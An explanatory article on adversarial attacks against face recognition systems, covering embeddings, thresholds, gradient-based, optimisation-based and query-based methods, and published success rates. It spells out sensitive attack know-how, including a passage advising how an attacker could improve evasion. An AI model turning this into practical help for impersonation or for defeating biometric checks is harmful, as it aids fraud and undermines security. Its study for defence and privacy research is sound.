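# Adversarial attacks on face recognition: how they work, what image resolution does to them, and how they are resisted

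## How face recognition decides, and what an attacker tries to change

A face recognition system compares images of faces to confirm or find out who a person is. Phones use face recognition to unlock, airports use it to check travellers, and police forces use it to compare photographs of suspects with files of mugshots. Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson built the earliest systems in the 1960s. A human operator marked points such as the pupils by hand, and a computer calculated 20 distances from them. In current systems, a neural network learns what to measure by training on millions of photographs. These networks are very accurate on ordinary images, but someone who knows how to compute the right changes can make a network's output badly wrong by altering a photograph, often too slightly for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial face.

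### From photograph to match

An image usually goes through several steps before it reaches the recognition network (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*). First, a face detector, often itself a neural network, finds the face and draws a box around it. Software crops the image to that box, then aligns the crop by rotating, scaling and shifting it until the features sit in standard positions. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020), a defence that detects and cleans perturbed faces, aligns faces using five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Finally, the software resizes the crop to the exact dimensions the network accepts, which are 160×160 pixels in FaceGuard and 112×112 for *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a recognition network that much of the attack literature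 targets.

This preprocessing has a large effect on accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, cite a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an older recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors. Cropping and resizing also matter to an attacker, because the network receives new pixels computed from the ones the attacker altered.

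Here, "resolution" means the number of pixels across the captured face, before any resizing. A surveillance frame may measure 1920×1080 pixels while a face at the far end of the corridor spans only 20, so the resolution of that face is 20 pixels. Enlarging the 20×20 crop to 112×112 increases the pixel count from 400 to 12,544, but the software interpolates the new pixels from their neighbours, so the enlarged image holds no more detail of the person.

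From the resized crop the network computes an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. ArcFace produces 512 numbers and FaceNet, according to *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), 128. The system then compares two embeddings *a* and *b*, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. FaceNet uses squared distance instead, but for vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos θ, so both measures rank faces identically.

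Photographs of one person land close together because training forces them to. Deng and colleagues train ArcFace as a classifier over the people in a training set, 85,000 of them in the largest set they refined. Each person *j* has a weight vector, which works as a kind of centre for that person's images, and θⱼ is the angle between an image's embedding and that centre. An ordinary classifier would only need the right person's centre to be the nearest. ArcFace adds a margin *m* to the angle with the right person, *y*, before it computes the loss for an image:

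$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here *s* is a fixed scale, 64, and *m* is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes every training image look further from its own centre than it is, so the network must pull the image closer to lower the loss. During training, the angle between an image and its centre shrinks from about 90 degrees to about 30.

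After training, Deng and colleagues discard the classifier and keep only the part that produces embeddings, because most of the people a deployed system must recognise were not in the training set. An attacker therefore usually has no class label to flip and must change the embedding instead.

### Thresholds and error rates

When a person enrols, the system stores a template, which is the embedding of their enrolment image, or an average of the embeddings if there are several images. A collection of templates is called a gallery, and a new image to be matched is called a probe. Verification (1:1) compares a probe with the template of one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. Identification (1:N) searches the whole gallery for a match to the probe.

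Two photographs of the same person never give identical embeddings, so someone has to choose a threshold, the similarity above which the system declares a match. Deb and colleagues set ArcFace's threshold at a cosine of 0.36. They computed it from all pairs of images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, so that 0.1% of the pairs showing two different people would pass. Of 484,514 pairs showing the same person, 99.82% passed. A cosine of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, well below what chance would produce, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

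The 0.36 threshold is specific to that network and that set of photographs. Croft and colleagues, who also use ArcFace, illustrate their attacks with a threshold of 0.15. A pair that scores 0.25 is a match at 0.15 but not at 0.36, so an attack's success rate means little without the threshold and its false accept rate.

The following measures recur throughout research on these attacks.

| Measure | Definition |
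|---|---|
| False accept rate (FAR) | Share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold |
| False reject rate (FRR) | Share of comparisons of a person with himself or herself that miss the threshold; the remainder is the true accept rate (TAR) |
| Equal error rate (EER) | The value of FAR and FRR at the threshold where the two are equal |
| Rank-one hit rate | Share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person has the highest score |
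| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person scores below the threshold or falls outside the top *R* candidates |

The equal error rate packs a system into one number, but few operators would choose to run there. In its current rules for logging in to US federal services, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. That is a deliberately lopsided bargain, since a rejected user can try again. (NIST uses "false match rate" for single comparisons and keeps "false accept rate" for whole transactions. Attack papers mostly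 write FAR for both.)

Rank-one hit rate has a different weakness in that it ignores the score. Every search has a top candidate, even when the person is not in the gallery. For searches where the person may be missing from the gallery, NIST (2021) defines the two identification rates in the table, which evaluators quote as a pair. In July 2024, for instance, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.001 for algorithms from the Japanese company NEC. NIST counts a miss whatever its cause, including a failure to find the face, so an attack that only prevents face detection also raises the FNIR.

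The FPIR rises with gallery size. NIST shows that if false matches are equally likely for everyone, the FPIR is roughly the number of enrolled people times the false match rate. With the 0.1% setting above and 100 people enrolled, about one stranger in ten sets off a false alarm; with 1,000 enrolled, the average search for a stranger returns one false candidate. NIST's largest test gallery holds 12 million people, so an FPIR of 0.001 there would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. Operators of large galleries must therefore set very strict thresholds, which make impersonation harder but evasion easier, because a smaller drop in a face's similarity score is enough to remove it from the results.

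### Evasion and impersonation

Deb and colleagues write an adversarial face as $x_{adv} = x + \delta$, where *x* is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the change to each pixel. The perturbation must be large enough to change the system's decision but small enough that a person still sees the same face.

An attacker may want the system to make either of two errors. In evasion, the system fails to recognise a person it should recognise, and in impersonation, it mistakes the person for someone the attacker has chosen. Deb and colleagues call evasion "obfuscation", as do Kilany and Mahfouz, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls it "dodging". In machine learning more broadly, "evasion" means any attack on a trained model, as opposed to poisoning its training data.

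To succeed, an attack has to move the similarity score across the threshold of 0.36. Suppose a man's unaltered probe scores 0.70 against his own template. If a perturbation lowers the score to 0.40, the system still declares a match, even though the embedding has moved a long way. If it lowers the score to 0.30, he evades recognition. For impersonation, suppose he scores 0.05 against a stranger's template. Raising that score to 0.30 is not enough, but at 0.40 the system accepts him as the stranger.

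In a search, whether an evasion attack succeeds can depend on the measure. The face that scores 0.30 against its own template may still top the candidate list if everyone else in the gallery scores lower, and an investigator who reads the list without applying a threshold would find him. The attack would then succeed as measured by FNIR at a threshold of 0.36 but fail as measured by rank-one hit rate.

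Deb and colleagues note that evasion is generally easier than impersonation, and the threshold may explain why. It is set so that 99.9% of comparisons between strangers fall below it. An evader can therefore push the embedding in almost any direction, while an impersonator has to move it into a region that one stranger's face in a thousand reaches by chance.

A false accept rate measures how often a system mistakes one person for another when nobody is trying to fool it. NIST's 1-in-10,000 requirement covers only these "zero-effort" impostors, and NIST gives this limitation as one of its reasons for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator. Accidental matches still have to be subtracted from an attack's claimed success rate. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), a study of impersonation, unaltered faces already pass as the target in 0.80% to 13.60% of cases, depending on the network and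 the photographs. An attack with a 15% success rate would add about 14 percentage points at the low end of that range but only 1.4 at the high end.

"Attacker" is a technical term here and applies regardless of motive. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of privacy methods, describes how people can use the same perturbations to keep their photographs out of face searches.

Adversarial faces are easy to confuse with frauds that supply a false face. A mask or a replayed video imitates a face in front of the camera, a deepfake is a synthetic or altered likeness of a person, and a morph blends two people's faces into one portrait so that both might match it. An adversarial perturbation instead leaves the visible face nearly unchanged and exploits the way the network computes its embedding. The usual safeguard against masks and replays checks whether the sample comes from a live person,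 which Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, distinguishes from checking whether it matches. The two kinds of attack sometimes overlap. *Adversarial Camouflage* lists perturbations that attackers wear as stickers, glasses or make-up, or project onto the face as light, and one 3D-printed design that got past both the recogniser and the anti-spoofing check.

### What the attacker knows, and which image carries the perturbation

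A white-box attacker has the target network's architecture and parameters, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. A black-box attacker has neither. The common workaround is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate network that the attacker controls and hope that it transfers, meaning it also fools the target. In *Adv-TGD*, the attacker has full access to three surrogates but no access to the target.

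An attacker's knowledge is seldom all or nothing, though papers tend to use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" as if it were. Croft and colleagues give their attacker the ArcFace model that the target runs but hide the target's face detector and resizing method, so the attack is white-box for the recognition model and black-box for the steps before it. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a "semi-white-box" case, in which the attacker needs the target only while training a generator of adversarial faces.

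It also matters which of the two compared images the attacker perturbs. Deb and colleagues perturb the probe and leave the enrolment image clean, which fits a person trying to get past a checkpoint. That person has to get the altered pixels into the system by uploading a file or feeding in data in place of the camera's output. NIST's guidelines treat the second method, called an injection attack, as a separate threat.

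Croft and colleagues do the reverse, perturbing 3,000 gallery images of 300 people and searching with clean probes. This matches the situation of someone who perturbs their photographs before posting them, in case a company later collects them into a gallery. That person cannot know which photograph of them will be used as the probe, so the perturbation has to work against any that might be. Averaging is another obstacle, because a template that combines ten photographs barely changes if only one is perturbed. But averaging needs more than one image per person, and in one of NIST's mugshot galleries, of 1.6 million people, 80.1% had only one.

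### How large a perturbation is

Researchers cap the size of δ with a perturbation budget, usually written ε, and measure it by a norm. Three are common, with *i* running over every colour value in the image:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the ordinary straight-line length of δ, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. These measures can rank the same changes very differently. A 112×112 colour image has 37,632 values, each from 0 to 255. Shifting every value by 8 produces a faint haze, with an L-infinity of 8, an L2 of about 1,552 and an L1 of 301,056. Shifting only the 300 values in a 10×10 patch by 100 makes the patch glaring, with an L2 of about 1,732, close to that of the haze, but an L-infinity of 100 and an L1 of 30,000.

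L-infinity is the usual choice for attacks that spread over the whole face. Croft and colleagues let pixel values shift by up to 8 in two of their attacks and 12 in the third, on a scale of 0 to 255. The scale needs checking each time because many programs, including FaceGuard's, convert pixel values to a range from −1 to 1, where a shift of 8 becomes 0.0625.

None of these norms measures what a person would notice, so Deb and colleagues also report structural similarity, an index on which identical images score 1. An attack that warps the geometry of the face scored 0.55, the lowest of the six they tried, yet ArcFace still accepted 68.03% of genuine pairs. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes small changes to every pixel, altered the images less conspicuously, scoring 0.89, but was a much stronger attack, with ArcFace accepting only 4.91% of genuine pairs.

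A very small perturbation can be enough to fool a known network, but often not an unknown one. *AEGIS* (2025), which perturbs 3D facial avatars instead of photographs, compared perturbations of several sizes on ten people. One attack searched for the smallest change that succeeds, which had an L2 norm of about 5.7 on that system's own scale, and a black-box verifier still accepted 90% of the avatars as the right person. The sample is tiny, but *Face De-Identification* describes the same trade-off across the field, where perturbations that work on surrogates often fail on unseen systems and enlarging them makes the face look less natural.

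## How adversarial faces are computed

A neural network turns an image into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, each of which has a derivative. Anyone who has the network's parameters can therefore calculate how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient with respect to the image is the list of these rates of change, one for each colour value. Engineers use the same method, called backpropagation, to train networks by calculating how the error depends on the parameters and adjusting them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image instead.

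Most of the standard attacks come from research on image classifiers, where the attacker wants a wrong label. Researchers have applied them to faces by treating each person as a class. Fooling a system that compares embeddings requires a different goal, but the attacker can use much the same methods.

### Following the gradient

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

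$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

*J* is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability. The sign function reduces each derivative to +1 or −1, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. If ε is 8, a value of 120 becomes 128 or 112. The attack computes the gradient only once.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes work using a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values. If the average size of a weight is *m*, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε*mn*. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same strength shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are equal in size,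 a typical random shift is about ε*m*√*n*. For a 112×112 colour image, which has 37,632 values, that is about 194 times smaller than the shift from the deliberate change.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the argument where it should hold exactly, on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. A far smaller change to a photograph, one step on the 256-step brightness scale, was enough to alter the label from GoogLeNet, a deep network.

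FGSM works on deep networks, but the linear explanation for it is at best incomplete. Deep networks are not linear overall. Many are linear only within small regions of the space of possible images, and the linear function changes from one region to the next. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version would usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the regions along the line between the two images. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the line crossed more borders than a line in a random direction did.

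The bends also suggest an improvement. A gradient describes the network accurately only near the image at which the attacker computed it, so a large step may overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

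Here α is the step size. After each step, the clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which makes 10 steps when ε is 8. That is enough for a value to move by the full ε, with a few steps to spare for changes of direction.

In a comparison on 50,000 photographs, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a classifier of everyday objects, at the smallest budget, 2. Raising the budget made little further difference until it passed 32. Accuracy approached zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. BIM caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48 and left the pictures intact.

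Both methods as written are untargeted, since they push the image away from its correct label without specifying which wrong label the classifier should give. A targeted attack replaces *y* with the label the attacker wants, *t*, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for *t* falls. On a face classifier, *t* is the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

PGD, the strong attack in FaceGuard's tests, is BIM with a random starting point inside the budget. The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), changes the direction of the steps. It keeps a running total *g* of the gradients so far and follows the sign of that total:

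$$g_{N+1} = \mu\, g_N + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_N, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_N, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{N+1} = x_N + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{N+1})$$

MI-FGSM's running total of gradients starts at zero. At each step, the method multiplies the old total by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, divided by its L1 norm so that gradients from different steps are on the same scale. If the scaled gradient for one pixel, in arbitrary units, is +3, −1 and +3 in three successive steps, BIM moves the pixel up, down and up. With μ at 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 5, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. With μ at 0, MI-FGSM is the same as iterated FGSM. The step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by more than ε.

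Momentum steadies the search and helps it escape poor local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss although an image with a higher loss exists further away. It also makes the resulting image more likely to transfer to other networks. Researchers still build on these older methods. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), for example, starts from FGSM, its iterated form, PGD and MI-FGSM.

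### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and the methods derived from it limit the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as much as they can within that limit. An attacker can also choose the outcome first and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 with L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The method found adversarial images reliably but slowly.

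Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made the search much more effective in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their L2 attack looks for a *w* that minimises

$$\left\|x' - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

with

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

The first term measures how far the new image *x′* is from the original, and the second measures how far the network is from giving the target label. The optimiser searches over *w* instead of the pixels because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps *x′* between 0 and 1, the full brightness range in this notation, for any value of *w*. The optimiser therefore never has to clip pixel values.

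*Z* stands for the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities at its last step. If the right person has a logit of 12 and the target has 9, *f* is 3, and it falls as changes to the image close the gap. When κ is 0, *f* reaches its minimum once the two logits are equal. Further changes only add to the distance from the original image, so the search settles where the target's logit is barely the highest. With a κ of 5, the target would have to lead by 5 before the search could settle. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their own attacks.

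Using logits also gets around a defence called defensive distillation, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes. Distillation can push a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the usual loss has almost no gradient, but the logits still vary.

The constant *c* sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the image stays close to the original but keeps its label; if it is too large, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. According to *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, the attacker finds a good value by binary search and solves the problem again for each candidate, usually with Adam, an optimiser also used to train networks. With five values of *c* and up to 1,000 iterations for each, one face can take 5,000 gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM.

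Carlini and Wagner also built versions for other measures of the size of a change. The L-infinity version penalises only the part of each pixel's change above a limit, and lowers the limit until it can no longer find a solution. The L0 version, which minimises the number of altered pixels, runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least.

*EAD* (2017), the elastic-net attack, keeps *f* from the L2 attack and adds an L1 penalty:

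$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

When β is 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner objective. The L1 term matters most for tiny changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with β at 0.1, changing one value by 0.01 adds 0.0001 through the squared penalty and 0.001 through the L1 penalty. Changing it by 0.5 adds 0.25 through the squared penalty and only 0.05 through the L1 penalty. The L1 term therefore penalizes faint changes spread over the whole face relatively heavily, so the solution tends to alter fewer pixels and leave the rest exactly as they were.

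The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), goes further in that direction by choosing individual pixels. It uses the derivatives of the classifier's outputs *F* instead of the derivative of the loss, and gives each pixel value *i* a score:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ or } \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[4pt] \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

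A value scores well only if raising it makes the target label more likely and all the other labels combined less likely. The attack changes the best-scoring value by a fixed amount, recomputes the scores and repeats until the label flips or it reaches the limit on changes. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports a 97% success rate with changes to 4.02% of the input values, but calls the method slow. One reason is that the usual implementation, described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), picks values in pairs, and a 112×112 colour image has about 708 million possible pairs.

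JSMA changes few pixels, but it can change each one by a large amount. In *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020) ran these attacks on face images of several sizes and let JSMA shift a pixel by 10%, 30% or 50% of the full range at a time, up to ten times per pixel.

### Attacking the embedding

Everything so far works on a label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the numbers inside the network instead. Their method takes a source image $I_s$, which the attacker will alter, and a guide image $I_g$, which the altered image should resemble from the network's side but not to a human eye:

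$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \;\|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $\phi_k(I)$ is the output of the network's layer *k*. If *k* is the layer that produces the embedding, the attack pulls the embedding of the altered face towards that of the guide, while no pixel may change by more than ε. This is a feature attack, as opposed to a classification attack, which aims at the label. (Some papers call it a "deep features" or "deep representation" attack.)

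The objective has a gradient, so an attacker can also minimise it with signed gradient steps or a similar method. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack that follows the gradient of the same Euclidean distance, in one step or many. The target can be any vector, not just the network's output for a particular image, so it can be a face template averaged over several photographs. To evade recognition, the attacker instead moves the embedding away from his or her own template.

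Since the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, reducing it raises the cosine. Suppose a man's unaltered probe scores 0.20 against a stranger's template, on a system with ArcFace's threshold of 0.36. His embedding is 78.5 degrees from that template, and the system accepts anything within 68.9 degrees. He only needs to turn his embedding 9.6 degrees toward the template to pass as the stranger. This lowers the squared distance from 1.60 to 1.28, so his embedding is still far from the stranger's when the system accepts him.

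Suppose also that he scores 0.70 against his own template, that the two templates are at right angles, and that the attack moves his embedding straight towards the stranger's. The two scores then change as follows.

| Stage | Cosine with the stranger's template | Cosine with his own template |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probe | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| System accepts him as the stranger | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Stranger's template becomes the nearest | 0.58 | 0.58 |
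| System stops accepting him as himself | 0.86 | 0.36 |

A real attack follows a less direct path, and the pixel cap may stop it early. The order of the stages still matters for judging an attack, because an attack that has reached one stage may not have reached the next.

*kNN-guided Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Falchi and Amato, 2020) adds a nearest-neighbour search to the feature attack, to imitate a system that identifies people from a gallery. The gallery holds one template for each of 500 people, which is the average embedding of that person's photographs. The attack starts from a photograph of one person and takes another person's template as its target. L-BFGS then alters the photograph to bring its embedding closer to that template. At every step, the program searches the gallery for the template nearest to the current embedding, and the attack stops when that template is the target.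 The untargeted version stops as soon as the nearest template belongs to anyone other than the person in the original photograph.

In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Massoli, Carrara and colleagues ran the attack with three caps on pixel change and at most 700 iterations. The targeted version succeeded on 95.6% of images with a cap of 5, on a scale from 0 to 255, and on 96.3% with a cap of 10. The larger cap helped so little because 84.7% of the pixels still changed by no more than 5. The untargeted version succeeded on 96.8% at every cap. For all these rates, an attack counted as a success if the nearest template belonged to the wrong person, even if that template was too far away to pass a similarity threshold.

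### Why a wrong label may not fool the system

A classifier, like a rank-one search, returns the person with the highest score and applies no threshold. It can therefore name someone a verification system would reject, or pass over someone the verification system would accept because another person scored higher.

At the second stage in the table, a verification system accepts the man as the stranger, but a classifier that ranked people by the same cosines would still name him correctly, because his own template is by far the closer one. The image would therefore fail as a classification attack. For the opposite case, suppose an attack changes the embedding so that it scores 0.30 against the stranger and 0.29 against the man himself. A classifier would now name the stranger, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.36 would accept the image as neither person, so the attacker would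 have evaded recognition without impersonating anyone.

Another difference is the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which scores each person using learned weights and both the length and direction of the embedding. An attack can exploit any of these to change the label. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the embeddings, so some of the attacker's effort goes into changes that don't affect the comparison.

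*kNN-guided Adversarial Attacks* measured how much this matters. Massoli and colleagues attached a classification layer for 500 people to SENet-50, a face recognition network, and attacked it with PGD and MI-FGSM. They then removed the layer and measured how far each adversarial embedding lay from the average embedding of the person it had been misclassified as. Finally, they set a plausible distance threshold and counted the images that fell within it.

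| Attack | Targeted images within the distance | Untargeted images within the distance |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.7% | 16.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Feature attack with nearest-neighbour search | 97.3% | 88.7% |

The researchers acknowledge that they assumed this threshold and did not tie it to a false accept rate. A looser threshold would have accepted more of the PGD and MI-FGSM images, so the exact percentages mean little. The size of the gap is harder to dismiss, because nearly all of the targeted classification attacks changed the label without bringing the face anywhere near the target person. Untargeted attacks did somewhat better, probably because they tend to end at a person who already resembled the source.

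### The attacks against a verification system

In the detection study, Massoli and colleagues measured the threshold instead of assuming it. To make adversarial faces for testing a detector, they used the 500 people in the test set of VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs, and an SE-ResNet-50 network that computes embeddings. They set the threshold at the equal error rate, which gave a cosine of 0.448, or about 63 degrees.

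To test impersonation, they took pairs of photographs of two different people and replaced the first photograph with an adversarial version aimed at the second person. To test evasion, they took pairs of photographs of the same person and replaced one with a version that the attack had moved to another identity. They compared the feature attack with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which they ran against a classifier of the same 500 people. Each cell below gives the percentage of pairs on the wrong side of the threshold before and after the attack.

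| Attack | Different people, at or above the threshold | Same person, below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Feature, targeted, cap 5 | 4.0 → 92.8 | 5.4 → 18.9 |
| Feature, targeted, cap 7 | 4.0 → 93.9 | 4.3 → 22.9 |
| Feature, targeted, cap 10 | 4.4 → 93.6 | 4.3 → 26.2 |
| Feature, untargeted, cap 5 | 19.9 → 81.5 | 4.1 → 9.9 |
| Feature, untargeted, cap 7 | 19.9 → 81.6 | 4.3 → 11.4 |
| Feature, untargeted, cap 10 | 19.8 → 81.1 | 4.1 → 12.5 |
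| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 50.5 → 34.9 | 4.0 → 17.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 8.0 → 9.3 | 4.0 → 6.2 |

When used for impersonation, the feature attack raised the share of impostor pairs that passed from 4.0% to 92.8% without changing any pixel by more than 5. But the system was lenient, since its threshold let through about one pair of strangers in 25 with no attack at all. A system that admitted only one in 1,000 would need a higher threshold, and fewer of the altered faces would reach it, though these figures don't show how many fewer. The attacker also had the advantage of knowing the network's parameters and the average embedding of each target.

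In the Carlini-Wagner row, 50.5% of the impostor pairs already passed before the targeted attack, in a system where about 4% should. Massoli and colleagues don't explain that starting figure. Taken literally, the fall to 34.9% means that the attack made the faces less like their targets, but the choice of pairs may have produced the high baseline, which would make the fall hard to interpret. Massoli and colleagues call the attack's behaviour in this test unpredictable and conclude that it is not very effective against verification. That conclusion is plausible, given the PGD and MI-FGSM results and the way the attack settles where the target label barely wins, but this row is weak evidence for it. A higher κ would have pushed the images further past the boundary and made the comparison fairer.

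The untargeted feature attack also has a high baseline, 19.9%, but this one can be explained. An untargeted attack tends to stop at whichever wrong person is easiest to reach, and the second photograph in each pair shows that person. Because the two people probably look somewhat alike, more of the pairs would pass even unaltered.

Evasion looks much harder in the table. The targeted feature attack with a cap of 5 raised the share of genuine pairs below the threshold from 5.4% to only 18.9%, and the untargeted one raised it to 9.9%. By contrast, Deb and colleagues say that evasion is generally the easier of the two.

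The stopping rule accounts for most of this. The program stops once another person's template is the nearest, which is the third stage in the example above. At that point the man scores 0.58 against both the stranger and himself. Both scores exceed 0.448, so the system accepts him as either person, and he has impersonated the stranger without evading recognition as himself. His score against his own template would fall below 0.448 only if the attack continued in the same direction until he scored about 0.78 against the stranger, but by then the program has already stopped.

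Massoli and colleagues make part of this argument. They explain that the untargeted attack evades less often than the targeted attack because it ends as soon as the search returns a different identity, and so moves no further from the original image. The same reasoning applies to the targeted attack, which usually has to move further but also stops at its first success.

The 18.9% therefore reflects when the program stopped more than how hard it is to hide a face. PGD hid faces far more effectively in FaceGuard's tests, though on a different network and with different settings. An attacker trying to evade this system would drop the guide image, push the embedding directly away from his own template, and stop only when the cosine had fallen below the threshold. Continuing a little past that point would be wise, since the system may compare the altered face with a photograph he has never seen.

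## Attacks without access to the target model

All the methods described so far need the target network's gradient, which the owner of a commercial service keeps private. Without it, an attacker can send images to the target and learn from its outputs, or he can make images that fool a surrogate network of his own and rely on them to fool the target too, which is called transfer. Queries give him feedback, but the owner can count them, charge for them and look for suspicious patterns. Transfer needs no contact with the target, so he may not find out that an image fails until he uses it.

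### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Some systems return a similarity score with each answer, and others return only a decision. A decision alone is much harder for an attacker to use, because nearly every small change to an image leaves the decision the same. The attack in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts from an image that already succeeds. To impersonate someone, it starts from that person's photograph and gradually makes it more like the attacker's, while the system still accepts it as the victim. To evade recognition, it starts from random noise.

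Each step adds a random change to the current image $x^*$ and spends one query. The program keeps the new image only if the system still gives the answer the attacker wants and the image has moved closer to his original photograph *x*. In symbols, it tries to lower

$$L(x^*) = \|x^* - x\|_2 + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system gives the wanted answer} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

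Purely random changes would almost never help. With tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one that leads back to *x*, so the step usually ends further from *x*. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of tries needed for one improvement grows at least as fast as the square of the number of dimensions. They therefore tilt every step towards *x*, and adjust the tilt so that about one try in five succeeds. They also shrink the search by drawing the changes on a 45×45 grid and enlarging them to 112×112. Each try alters only a twentieth of the grid values, favouring those that helped before.

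The next table gives their results for impersonation attacks on ArcFace, averaged over 500 pairs of photographs. The boundary attack is an earlier method that walks at random along the border between acceptance and rejection. Each figure is the typical change to a colour value on a 0 to 255 scale, calculated from the mean squared error in the paper.

| Queries | Dong and colleagues | Boundary attack |
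|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Given enough queries, the two methods achieve nearly the same result, so the gain is almost entirely in speed. The search was slower against a face verification service from the Chinese company Tencent. With up to 10,000 queries per pair, the typical change was still about 13, roughly what the search reached on ArcFace after 1,000. That test used only ten pairs, and the researchers set the acceptance threshold themselves, at a score of 90.

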